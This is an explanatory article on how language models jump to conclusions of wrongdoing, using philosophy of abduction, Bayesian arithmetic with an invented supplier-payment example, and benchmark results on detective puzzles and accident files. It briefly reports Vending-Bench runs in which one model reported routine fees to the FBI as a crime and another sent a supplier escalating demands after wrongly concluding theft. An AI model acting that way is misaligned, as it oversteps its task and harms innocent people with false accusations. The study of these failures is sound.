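# Premature Conclusions and Neglected Innocent Explanations When Language Models Reason About Suspicious Facts

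## How suspicious facts support or fail to support a conclusion of wrongdoing

Language models, the text-predicting systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read a lot of material about what people have done, such as company accounts, case summaries and users' complaints about colleagues. Some facts in this material look like wrongdoing but have an innocent explanation, meaning a hypothesis that accounts for them without anyone having done wrong. A model that concludes someone is guilty anyway may make a false attribution. This term covers judging that someone did wrong when they did not, and judging someone guilty when the evidence does not establish it, even if the judgment later proves correct.

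Judging whether a model has concluded too much requires an account of how much the facts allowed it to conclude. Philosophers of science and statisticians have each developed such an account, and one example with invented numbers can illustrate both. A company requires a director's approval for any payment of $10,000 or more. A model reviewing the accounts finds three payments of $9,800 to one supplier within two months. An employee who wanted to keep a large invoice away from the director would split it this way. But an ordinary instalment contract would produce the same three ledger entries, for example if the director approved a $29,400 job at signing and the supplier billed for it in three stages.

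### Abduction and inference to the best explanation

The step from the payments in the ledger to a hypothesis about them is what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, reasoning from observed facts to a hypothesis that would explain them. It is not deduction, because nothing in the ledger entails fraud. In Peirce's schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces in *Peirce on Abduction*, a surprising fact, C, is observed, and C is just what one would expect if some hypothesis, A, were true, so there is "reason to suspect" A. Peirce meant the conclusion to be this weak, because abduction only proposes a hypothesis. We then derive testable consequences from it by deduction, and judge it by induction only after the tests. Applied to the ledger, the schema gives a reason to suspect fraud and an equally valid reason to suspect an instalment contract.

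The philosopher Harry Frankfurt noticed a gap in Peirce's schema in 1958. Hypothesis A appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of it before the inference starts. The schema therefore doesn't help someone who has never thought of instalments.

Philosophers today mostly use "abduction" for a stronger inference, which Gilbert Harman named inference to the best explanation in 1965. In this inference, a reasoner concludes that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis. Harman adds that one "must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before the inference is warranted (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*). Peter Lipton later divided the process into two stages, generating a limited set of plausible candidates and then selecting the best of them. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey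 of abductive reasoning in language models by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), sorts the literature by that division because a system may be good at choosing between explanations but poor at producing them.

A single new fact can overturn even a well-made inference of this kind. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give the example of a missing laptop and footprints by the window. Burglary explains both, until a friend messages to apologise for borrowing the laptop. Deduction is different because no added premise can undo a valid deductive conclusion.

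The standard objection to inference to the best explanation comes from Bas van Fraassen and applies directly to accusations. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen himself, argue that we can choose only among the explanations we have thought of, and the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. Concluding that it is true requires the further assumption that the true explanation is usually among those considered, and van Fraassen sees no reason to make that assumption.

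The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) discusses several replies. Lipton and Alan Musgrave would permit the inference only when the best explanation is also good enough in itself. This condition does little to protect the supplier, because fraud explains the payments very well. The problem with inferring fraud is that something else explains them too. Theo Kuipers would weaken the conclusion, so that the reasoner infers only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the rivals considered. A reasoner could safely believe that fraud explains the ledger better than coincidence does, but that belief would not justify reporting anyone. Another proposal adds a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", so that the list covers every possibility. But a catch-all makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how well it explains anything.

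That last difficulty arises here because "the supplier is innocent" is itself a catch-all. It covers instalment contracts, monthly retainers, a price list that happens to stop at $9,800, and coincidence. Nobody can judge how well innocence explains the three payments without first naming some specific innocent explanations.

### Bayes' rule and the supplier payments

Probability theory makes the damage measurable. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society on nurses and doctors suspected of killing patients, state Bayes' rule in the form that suits accusations best:

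posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before considering the evidence. They depend on the base rate, which is the share of comparable people who have done the thing in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is guilty than if the person is innocent. The posterior odds are the odds of guilt after combining the prior odds with the likelihood ratio.

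Suppose 1% of the company's supplier accounts involve fraud, half the fraudulent accounts show the pattern of payments just under the limit, and 5% of the innocent ones show it too. The prior odds of fraud are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. The posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. The pattern makes fraud about nine times as likely, which is a good reason to look at the contract, but fraud remains unlikely.

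Now suppose the reviewer overlooks instalment contracts. The 5% figure is the total for all the innocent explanations of the pattern. Each explanation contributes the share of innocent accounts it applies to, multiplied by the chance that those accounts show the pattern. If 7% of innocent accounts run on instalments of about this size and 70% of those show the pattern, instalments contribute 4.9 of the 5 percentage points. Other explanations, chiefly coincidence, contribute the remaining 0.1. A reviewer who thinks only of coincidence therefore uses 0.1% instead of 5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 500, odds of fraud of 500 to 99, and a probability of fraud of about 83%.

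| In 10,000 supplier accounts (invented) | Fraudulent | Innocent | Fraud among accounts with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,900 | – |
| Accounts with the pattern | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| Accounts with the pattern, instalments overlooked | 50 | about 10 | 83% |

The reviewer left some 485 innocent suppliers out of the comparison because nobody had thought of the reason for their invoices. This is an example of van Fraassen's bad lot. The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, and the reviewer did not overestimate how common fraud is. The ratio of 500 correctly compares fraud with coincidence, but it leads to a false attribution when the reviewer reads it as a comparison of fraud with innocence.

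Courts have made the same mistake in real cases. A Dutch court convicted the paediatric nurse Lucia de Berk in 2003 of murdering children in her care, after a criminologist testified that the probability of so many deaths falling in her shifts by chance was one in 342 million. Statisticians later found that the calculation relied on an unrealistic model, biased data collection and a faulty method of combining results from three hospitals, and that the probability may have been as high as one in 25. Green and colleagues describe innocent explanations that the criminologist's figure left out. At one hospital, most of the recorded deaths came in the morning, when most nurses are on duty, so most full-time nurses there see more deaths during their shifts than occur outside them. A conscientious nurse also checks on patients more often and finds deaths sooner, so more of them are recorded in her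 shifts. A court acquitted de Berk at a retrial in 2010.

An innocent explanation does not clear anyone. If 10% of a company's supplier accounts were fraudulent, the same pattern, with the same correct likelihood ratio of 10, would make fraud slightly more likely than not, at 53%.

Philosophers disagree about how explanation and probability fit together. Lipton thought that judgments about what explains what should guide the choice of priors and likelihoods, while Igor Douven defends versions of abduction that give good explanations more probability than Bayes' rule allows. The dispute matters less for suspicion than it might, because on either view an explanation that nobody has thought of receives no weight.

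### Four failures

A false attribution can enter this reasoning at four places. We separate them because fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a prompt that asks for innocent explanations does not help a model that already lists them but gives them no weight.

**Never forming the innocent explanation.** The reviewer who does not think of instalments makes this mistake. Intelligent, well-meaning people can make it too. Green and colleagues point out that accused nurses, their lawyers, their expert witnesses, the hospital and the police may all fail to think of the alternative. When deaths rose on a neonatal ward in England, suspicion of misconduct lasted until a medical statistician and a neonatologist together found an explanation that neither could have found alone. The statistician worked out the date of the rise, and the neonatologist recognised it as the date on which the ward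 changed its supplier of milk formula.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which language models run a vending-machine business over many months, contains a cruder example. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine and then announced that it had closed the business. The simulation kept charging the routine $2 daily fee because the business had never closed, but the model reported the charges to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The model is now several generations old and had already made serious errors in the run before the accusation, so the example illustrates the failure but is not evidence of how common it is.

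A reviewer may consider the innocent explanation, instalment contracts, and still misjudge the probability of fraud. One way is to neglect the base rate. Treating the likelihood ratio of 10 as the odds of fraud gives a probability of 91% instead of 9%. Another is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. A reviewer who makes this mistake reasons that because only 5% of innocent accounts look like this, the chance of fraud must be 95%.

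Models make the base-rate error on textbook problems. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, describes a model that was asked for the probability that a defective item came from machine A. Machine A made 60% of the output with a 5% defect rate, and machine B made the other 40% with a 3% defect rate. The model ignored the shares of output and divided 5 by 8, which gives 62.5%; the right answer is 5/7, or about 71%. If machine A had made only 1% of the items, the same method would still give 62.5%, but the right answer would be about 1.7%. Accusations of rare crimes also involve low base rates. According to *CogBias* (2026), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, and other work found that stating the figures as counts, as in the table above, reduces the error in both people and models. *BASIL* (2025) cites a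 study in which models' changes of belief departed further from Bayes' rule than people's did. These are second-hand summaries of work on older models, and they concern puzzles that supply the numbers, whereas a model reading a ledger has to estimate the likelihoods itself.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested how models reason from likelihoods they supply themselves, in a case that involved no accusation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were told that of a man and a woman at a hospital, one was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of the two had recently performed surgery. In 99 to 100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. That is close to the truth, but a zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the conclusion becomes certain however low the base rate is. When Claude had to state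 the likelihoods first, it then gave a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions; when it gave its conclusion before the likelihoods, the median was 95%. If a model likewise assumed that an honest supplier would never send a particular kind of invoice, it would rule out innocence before looking at anything else. The experiment does not show whether models reason this way about accusations.

Premature closure means committing to a conclusion before the available information supports one. Doctors use the term for diagnoses settled too early. In the example, the decisive evidence is a signed instalment contract. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a search of the files finds one for 90% of the innocent accounts with the pattern and for 5% of the fraudulent ones, because some fraudsters forge paperwork. If the contract is there, the probability of fraud falls from 9% to under 1%. If it is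 missing, the probability rises to about 49%. Either result changes the probability far more than further thought about the three payments would.

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models generate explanations but don't check them against the world unless other systems enable them to. A model with access to a company's files can check, but it may accuse somebody before opening the right file. In another *Vending-Bench* run, Claude 3.5 Haiku paid a supplier, checked its inventory once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept the money. It never found the delivery, and it sent the supplier daily demands with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second.

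Waiting for more evidence can also lead to a conviction. In 1998 the English police looked into the high death rate among the patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor, and found too little to charge him. They later learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour, and further investigation showed that he had given lethal doses of sedatives to healthy patients and falsified their records. A court found him guilty of 15 murders in 2000. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that any given practitioner is a serial killer at around one in millions, so even if a cluster of deaths were a million times more probable under murder than under chance, chance might still be the more likely explanation until other evidence changed the odds, as the wills and records did in Shipman's case.

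**Taking the accusation as given.** A user may ask a model why a supplier split its invoices to get round the approval limit, which assumes that the supplier did so. Answering a question as if a false or unverified claim built into it were true is called false-premise acceptance. In terms of Bayes' rule, it amounts to starting with a 100% prior probability of guilt, which no evidence can lower. A milder form treats the accusation as making guilt and innocence equally likely. Payments that are ten times as likely if the supplier is guilty as if it is innocent then raise the probability of guilt to 91%. An accusation can be evidence, but its strength depends on how often this accuser, with this knowledge, accuses innocent people, and a model that has only the accuser's account is badly placed to judge that.

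An accusation can also change the evidence that later seems to confirm it. Green and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where deaths double from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unconnected with a newly hired nurse. Unbiased reviewers would class 10% of deaths as suspicious in both years, giving 10 before she arrived and 20 after. If reviewers who know of the allegation class 15% as suspicious when she might have been involved and 5% when she could not have been, the counts become 5 and 30. The apparent risk is then six times as high, and the odds of so large a difference arising by chance are about 1 in 150, even though the nurse has done nothing wrong. A language model that reads the resulting file is given a count of 30 suspicious deaths, but the file may not record how reviewers decided which deaths were suspicious.

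### Two error rates

Testing a model for false attributions takes a set of cases in which someone already knows who was guilty. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, who study models that predict criminal verdicts from written facts, use two measures:

- false guilty rate = innocent cases judged guilty ÷ all innocent cases
- false not-guilty rate = guilty cases judged not guilty ÷ all guilty cases

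A model can bring either error rate to zero without reading the file, by acquitting everyone (a false guilty rate of 0% and a false not-guilty rate of 100%) or by convicting everyone (the reverse). Between those extremes, moving the decision threshold, the probability of wrongdoing above which a judge or agent convicts, reports or acts, generally lowers one rate and raises the other. Jeong and Lee's first experiment shows how much the two rates can differ when only the prompt changes. They tried four prompts: a plain request for a verdict, a request to extract the facts under fixed headings first, a request to reason in three legal steps (offence, justification, personal responsibility), and a combination of the last two. The final column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict, which is the share of guilty cases that the model convicted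 divided by the share of innocent cases that it convicted.

| Prompt | False guilty rate | False not-guilty rate | Likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.64% | 70.36% | 1.0 |
| Fact extraction | 56.07% | 21.79% | 1.4 |
| Three legal steps | 17.86% | 78.21% | 1.2 |
| Extraction and three steps | 53.21% | 3.93% | 1.8 |

Judging these prompts requires both error rates. The three legal steps produced the lowest false guilty rate, but the model also acquitted more than three quarters of the guilty defendants. It acquitted the fewest guilty defendants under the combination, where it convicted more than half the innocent ones. Jeong and Lee use the term guilty bias for this tendency to find guilt even when the stated facts do not establish it. Under the plain prompt, the model convicted 30% of innocent defendants and the same share of guilty ones, so its verdicts carried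 no information about who was guilty, which the false guilty rate alone would not show.

Overall accuracy is an inadequate measure because it depends on how common wrongdoing is, just as Green and colleagues note that a medical test's share of right answers depends on how common the disease is. A reviewer who cleared every supplier in the invented company would be right 99% of the time but miss every guilty one. When wrongdoing is rare, even a reviewer with a low false guilty rate can report mostly innocent suppliers. A reviewer who reported every account with the payment pattern would have a false guilty rate of only 5%, but 495 of the 545 suppliers reported would be innocent.

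Both rates also miss one kind of false attribution. They measure only whether the verdict is true, so a model that declares fraud based on three payments and happens to be right counts as correct. To detect this error, an experimenter has to include cases where the correct answer is that there is not yet enough evidence to decide, and let the model give that answer.

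## What tests of abductive reasoning show about choosing an explanation

Most tests of abductive reasoning leave out cases where the facts don't settle the explanation. The test-maker gives a language model some observations, asks for the explanation, and marks the response against a single answer fixed in advance. A high score shows that the model is good at arriving at the expected answer, but not that it would withhold a conclusion when the facts leave the matter open. Only a few tests, most of them from 2026, check for that.

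### A stolen base and four suspects

The True Detective dataset is typical of the tests built from mysteries. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper comparing people and models on detective cases, the dataset consists of multiple-choice puzzles of around 1,200 words from an online puzzle platform. In one of them, an autographed second base disappears from a display case. The model reads the story and must choose exactly one of four people as the thief: Coach Joe Morgan, Mary Thornton, Randy Newsom or Shorty Gilstrap.

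According to the answer key, Mary stole the base. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) includes two correct solutions by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Both cite the facts that Mary had the principal's keys, reopened the case after the others had left, and wore a sweater large enough to hide the base. She also moved a trophy, which would ordinarily be a good reason to open a display case, but in one solution the model calls this a "pretext". That reading is fair here because the question guarantees that one of the four suspects stole the base. The answer options don't include the possibility that somebody put the base away in a cupboard and forgot it.

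In other tests, the model writes the explanation itself. ART, a dataset of very short stories, has both a multiple-choice and a written form. In one story, the narrator's wife has a public holiday off, and the couple then spend a relaxing evening on the couch. In the multiple-choice form, the model chooses whether the couple spent the day cycling at the lake or had no time to do anything. In the written form, it supplies the missing event, and a second language model judges whether this explanation matches the dataset's answer.

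### Choosing an explanation and producing one

Salimi and colleagues surveyed more than 60 papers and found that researchers use "abduction" for both tasks, and that many studies test only one of them. They also compared models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4, on nine datasets. They warn that higher accuracy on such benchmarks does not necessarily mean that a model is reasoning its way to an explanation, and they criticise the benchmarks for being shallow and presenting everything at once.

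*AbductionBench*, a larger comparison by an overlapping team, tests eight models from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families on 27 datasets, using 50 records from each. In 21 datasets the model gets all its evidence at the start, in five it has to ask for evidence, and in one the evidence arrives in batches. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average, 67% on the tasks where it wrote out its reasoning. The eight models don't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so the scores don't establish the limit of what current systems can do.

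The models were much better at choosing explanations than at writing them. On ART they averaged 84.5% when choosing and 38.2% when writing; on e-CARE, a dataset about everyday causes, they averaged 82.8% and 47.5%. Some of this gap comes from the marking, because guessing between two options scores 50% and a plausible written explanation can still fail to match the key. But guessing doesn't explain the whole gap. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, it must know about 69% of the answers to score 84.5% on two-option items, and 69% is still far above 38.2%.

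A model reviewing the supplier payments has to write its own explanation, like a model given the writing task. It has no list of options that includes "instalment contract", so its score on multiple-choice items is a poor guide to whether it would produce that explanation.

Models have improved a lot on True Detective. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles in 2023, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 73.3% of the *AbductionBench* sample. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the puzzles were on the web before the newer models were trained. Models may also remember the answers to WHODUNIT, which asks for the culprit in published detective novels, although some versions swap the characters' names to make recall harder.

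A wrong answer on True Detective is an accusation against an innocent character, and Gemini still got about one puzzle in four wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna made such an error on a puzzle in which a signed book goes missing while everyone is looking for a cat. Somebody has tucked a note into chapter 16, which a boy called Rusty is known to care about. In the second sentence of its answer, the model takes the note as evidence that Rusty is the thief, then reads his sadness over the book as a further sign of guilt. The puzzle's official answer is Uncle Ezra, a practical joker who controlled the hiding place and staged the theft. In another attempt, the same model reached Ezra from largely the same events.

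Salimi and colleagues compared the reasoning that models wrote before right and wrong answers. The successful reasoning used more of the observations (72% against 61%) and compared the candidates more thoroughly. Unresolved contradictions were more common in the unsuccessful reasoning from the first steps on. Models first considered their eventual answer halfway through on average, whether it was right or wrong. This is a reason not to treat an early favourite as a mistake in itself, at least when all the evidence is available from the start. These measurements are limited because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and because another language model scored the reasoning without a systematic check of its reliability.

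Favouring an explanation early did much more harm when the evidence arrived in batches. *AbductionBench* took cases from AthenaBench, a dataset in which a model reads about a cyberattack and names the group responsible, and split each case into four to six turns. The model named a group after every turn, and in 78.5% of 400 episodes it named the same group each time. The published accuracies imply that the model's first answer was wrong in 326 episodes, and it later corrected itself in only seven of them, about 2%.

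Of the *AbductionBench* tasks, this one most resembles a real accusation, and the models did badly on it. The reason is less clear. A model that never learned which group uses which methods can't correct its answer however carefully it reads, and the experimenters had turned the models' built-in reasoning off or down to its minimum. The format also didn't let the models decline to answer, so a model that gave its first guess a 10% chance would still have had to name that group, and would have seemed as unwilling to change its answer as a model that was sure.

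### Tests that include "neither" and "nothing happened"

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) did let models decline to choose an explanation. Each of its 216 problems states a rule and an observation and asks which hypothesis would explain the observation. For example, the rule is that all the things that were in the bag are white, and the observation is that these balls are white. The options are that the balls were in the bag, that they were not, and "Neither is a good explanation". The answer marked correct is that they were in the bag, because that, together with the rule, would explain why they are white. In half the problems, the answer marked correct is "neither".

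The researchers then swapped the observation and the hypothesis to make a matching set of deduction problems, where the model has to say what follows. GPT-4 scored 42% on abduction and 72% on deduction. When the prompt included eight worked examples, its deduction score rose to 96% and its abduction score fell to 29%. Llama 3 70B did best on abduction with worked examples, at 75%, but it too scored higher on deduction, at 85%.

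Without examples, GPT-4 never chose "neither" in the 108 abduction problems where it was the right answer. In each of these problems, one of the other two options follows logically from the rule and the observation. For example, if all waterproof things are sold at the shop, and these shoes are waterproof, then the shoes must be sold at the shop, but that doesn't explain why they are waterproof. The error counts that Abe and colleagues give imply that GPT-4 picked the option that follows in 103 of the 108 problems. This suggests that it mostly confused what must be true with what would explain the observation, which is a different mistake from being too eager to explain things or accusing someone on thin evidence.

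The deduction problems come closer to premature accusation. In these, the correct answer is "neither" when no conclusion follows. For example, if all the balls in a bag are white, it doesn't follow that some white balls came from that bag. Similarly, if invoice-splitters send bills just under the limit, it doesn't follow that a supplier who sends such bills is splitting invoices. GPT-4 drew a conclusion in 60 of the 108 cases where none followed. With worked examples in the prompt, it did so in six. This suggests that prompting may help, but the puzzles are artificial and the examples covered exactly the patterns the model was then tested on.

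Abe and colleagues also found a belief bias, meaning that the models did worse when a rule contradicted common sense, such as a rule that everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy. On abduction without examples, GPT-4 scored 35% on these problems and 47% on problems with believable rules. That difference is only eight problems out of 66, which is weak evidence, but all four models tested did worse on the unbelievable rules. If the bias carries over to suspicion, a model would undervalue an innocent explanation that is true but strange. All four models are now old, including a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current systems may not make these errors at the same rate.

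In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) gave more recent models the Elenchos test, which they built from formal systems such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language for defining and applying functions. The model gets a reference system and a copy whose rules may have changed. It probes the copy, decides whether anything is different, and if so names the altered rules from a fixed list of possible kinds of change. Models often noticed that a system had changed but struggled to identify the change. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them. Letting the models reason for longer helped only modestly, though the researchers consider this finding preliminary.

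Similarly, a model reviewing a company's accounts could rightly notice something odd about three payments of $9,800 but give the wrong reason for it. Correctly noticing the oddity is no evidence that the model's explanation is correct. The unchanged copies test for false alarms, which occur when a model reports a change in one of them. The finding that gives the paper its title concerns the changed copies, so it does not show how often models raise false alarms.

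### What a single keyed answer rewards

Under the usual marking, a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing. A model that thinks Mary has a 30% chance of being the thief should therefore name her, because naming her earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns zero. The same holds at 1%. Now suppose that a wrong name costs *k* points and declining still earns zero. With probability *p* that the named person did it, naming them earns on average

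*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A penalty of one point makes 50% the lowest probability at which accusing someone pays, and a penalty of nine points makes it 90%. Marking without a penalty amounts to a decision threshold of zero.

Guaranteeing a culprit is a separate source of distortion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four suspects in the baseball puzzle start out equally likely to have taken the base, and that the clues are four times as probable if Mary took it as if any other suspect did. The probability that she took it is then 4/7, or 57%. Now suppose there was initially an 80% chance that nobody stole the base, leaving 5% for each suspect, and that the clues are as probable in that case as if one of the other three stole it. The probability that Mary stole it drops to 17%. She is the most likely suspect in both versions,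 so a model that can't tell the two situations apart could still get full marks on a test that asks only for a name.

Some tests deliberately guarantee that the culprit is among the suspects. The instructions for writing detective puzzles in *Com²* (2025), a commonsense reasoning benchmark, require the real criminal to be one of the suspects and "None of the above" to be the last option, so "None of the above" is never right. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the prompt for a murder-mystery game tells the model to catch the culprit "as quickly as possible", although it also warns against settling on one suspect too soon. Both choices are acceptable in a puzzle, but they mean that a model could get a perfect score even if it were disposed to accuse somebody every time.

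*WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot for a test in which models must pick out the sentences that count as evidence, also criticizes WHODUNIT because naming the culprit doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A model that names the right culprit because the character seemed suspicious gets the same mark as one that noticed a clue, such as a stopped clock.

### Whether better ranking protects the innocent

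Defenders of these tests can reasonably reply that a model that gets better at ranking explanations should also get better at recognizing when an innocent one is best, since innocent explanations are among those it ranks. The puzzle about the book supports this, because the careful comparison that pointed to Ezra also cleared Rusty.

Edge Delta's *RCA Bench* offers more systematic support. Edge Delta sells software for monitoring computer systems, and in its test, models must identify which commit (a saved change to a program's code) caused an outage. The company mixes the commit that caused the outage with dozens that didn't, often including one that went live just before the trouble started. In eight of the 36 incidents, the right answer is "none" because the outage had another cause, such as an expired security certificate or a failure at an outside payment provider. The table shows some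 of the 34 models, and its middle column is calculated from the published pass rates.

| Model | Named the guilty commit (84 trials) | Answered "none" when no commit was to blame (24 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 90% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56% | 25% |
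| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 29% |

The best models do well in both columns and the weakest do badly in both, which is consistent with the reply. Among models in the middle, the two abilities don't always go together. Kimi K2 Thinking was much better than GPT-5.4 mini at finding guilty commits but much worse at recognising when there was none. The marking may also contribute to these results, since blaming a planted innocent commit scores zero, while other wrong answers can earn up to half a point if they diagnose the failure soundly. The benchmark is a vendor's own, and it tests judgements about code, about which models have presumably absorbed fewer prejudices than about people.

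A more serious limit on this evidence is that *RCA Bench* gives the model the information it needs to find the innocent explanation. The payment provider's outage, for example, appears in a status feed that the model can read. Ranking explanations well is enough when the record favours one of them. In many suspicious cases the record favours none of them, and the model should then leave the question open.

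Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, tested that situation with files from real investigations of transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. The model requests evidence over several turns, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and lists what is missing. In 41 of the 64 test cases, the official investigation could not determine the cause. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest average in *AbductionBench*, identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but it closed 17 of the 41 undetermined ones. Another language model judged that 91% of its answers presented as established something that the evidence only suggested.

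One of those files concerns a small plane that failed to climb on take-off and hit trees. A test after the accident found low compression in one cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini closed the case, even though it wrote that nobody could determine the precise reason for the low compression.

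Bi and colleagues also compared removing the evidence crucial to a conclusion with removing the same number of other items. Removing the crucial evidence lowered Gemini's rate of closing cases by only seven points more than removing the other items did. The difference should have been large if Gemini had been closing cases because the evidence established a cause. Training a much smaller model on worked investigations raised its difference from 6 to 26 points. The trained model left nearly all the undetermined cases open, but it also closed fewer than half of the cases it should have closed. These findings are about causes, and accident investigators may have their own reasons for caution in their reports, but the experiment does separate choosing the best explanation, which Gemini did well, from knowing whether that explanation is good enough.

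Only *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) tests the same restraint with people as the suspects. Models search the records of a simulated population of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and lose points for naming a culprit the records don't support. Most current models do so despite the penalty. A few frontier models abstain when the evidence is insufficient, but even they sometimes treat being near an incident as taking part in it, or a firearm licence or criminal record as evidence of involvement. Many innocent people live near crimes or own guns, so facts like these have likelihood ratios not far above 1. A model that uses them to rank suspects may well rank the right person first and still have almost no grounds for an accusation.

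## Whether models produce rival explanations and look for evidence against their own

A model needs at least two explanations that fit a record to recognise that the record leaves a question open. It can then settle the question by finding evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is true. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test these steps by grading the set of hypotheses a model offers or the evidence it looks for next. Nearly all of them use puzzles or scientific problems in which nobody is accused of anything.

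### Measuring a set of explanations

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, built problems that have many correct answers and listed all of the answers in advance. In one kind of problem, a model sees stacks of blocks from above and has to describe a structure that would look like that. The view doesn't show how high the stacks are, so three stacks of one to three blocks each could stand in 27 ways. The model proposes many structures, a program checks them, and three measures describe the result:

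- validity = proposals that fit the observations ÷ all proposals
- uniqueness = proposals that don't repeat an earlier one ÷ all proposals
- recovery = distinct valid proposals ÷ all valid hypotheses

Suppose that exactly five explanations fit the three payments of $9,800: invoice-splitting, an instalment contract, a monthly retainer, a price list that stops at $9,800, and coincidence. A model answers ten times, giving invoice-splitting nine times and coincidence once. Its validity is 100% because every answer fits the facts, its uniqueness is 20% because only two of the ten answers are distinct, and its recovery is 40% because it gave two of the five explanations. Measuring validity alone would miss the repetition and the three omitted explanations.

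The strongest models that Chen and colleagues tested behaved somewhat like this when the set of valid answers was large. On cause-and-effect problems with 160 valid answers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 gave no invalid answers but found only 71%, 72% and 58% of the valid ones, respectively. Sampling three times as many answers didn't reliably help on the hardest problems, which asked for logical formulas. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may find more of the valid answers.

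More samples help little when a model strongly prefers a few answers. If a hypothesis has probability *p* of appearing in any one answer, the chance that it appears at least once in *N* independent answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each answer has a 2% chance of including a particular rival explanation, the chance of seeing it at least once is 18% in ten answers and 87% in a hundred. If the chance per answer is zero, collecting more answers will not produce it.

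Recovery counts every hypothesis equally, which suits problems about blocks better than problems about suspicious facts. In the invented company, instalment contracts explained 98% of the innocent accounts that showed the payment pattern. A model that listed only the other four explanations would score 80% for recovery but miss the most common one. For accusations, it is more useful to measure whether the model lists the true but less obvious explanation at all.

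*Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) reports a measure of this kind for a system that matches facts to entries in a large classification scheme. Each hypothesis the model writes retrieves 200 candidate entries, and the measure is how often the correct entry is among them. One hypothesis found it for 63% of facts, and four ordinary samples together found it for 74%. When the prompt asked for four different hypotheses, their results overlapped less, but together they found the correct entry for only 66% of facts because each hypothesis was a worse guess. A more varied set of explanations is therefore not necessarily more likely to include the correct one. A model asked for varied explanations of the payments could offer invoice-splitting, bribery and money laundering, which all assume wrongdoing.

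Real cases don't come with a complete list of valid explanations, so researchers need something else to compare a model's explanations with. *LiTEx* (2025) uses explanations that people wrote for the same items. It plots these and GPT-4o's explanations as points by meaning, then checks whether the region spanned by the model's points encloses the people's. This can overstate how many of the people's explanations the model covered, since the region may enclose one that the model never gave. *Before the Action* (2026) comes closer to suspicious events, because some of its reference hypotheses come from official safety investigations. However, its instructions call for hypotheses that differ from the official probable cause in detail or angle, so a model that matches them hasn't necessarily found the cause.

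### Inability and failure to volunteer

A model that never mentions instalment contracts as an innocent explanation may be unable to generate that explanation, or it may generate it only when asked. Asking for innocent explanations can help only in the second case.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly asked frontier models to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave only Euclid's classical proof. Many other proofs are known, and the models could probably have produced one on request. They made no mistake, since nobody had asked for an unusual proof. But a model that explains the supplier's payments the same way every time may also be able to give other explanations that it doesn't offer without being asked.

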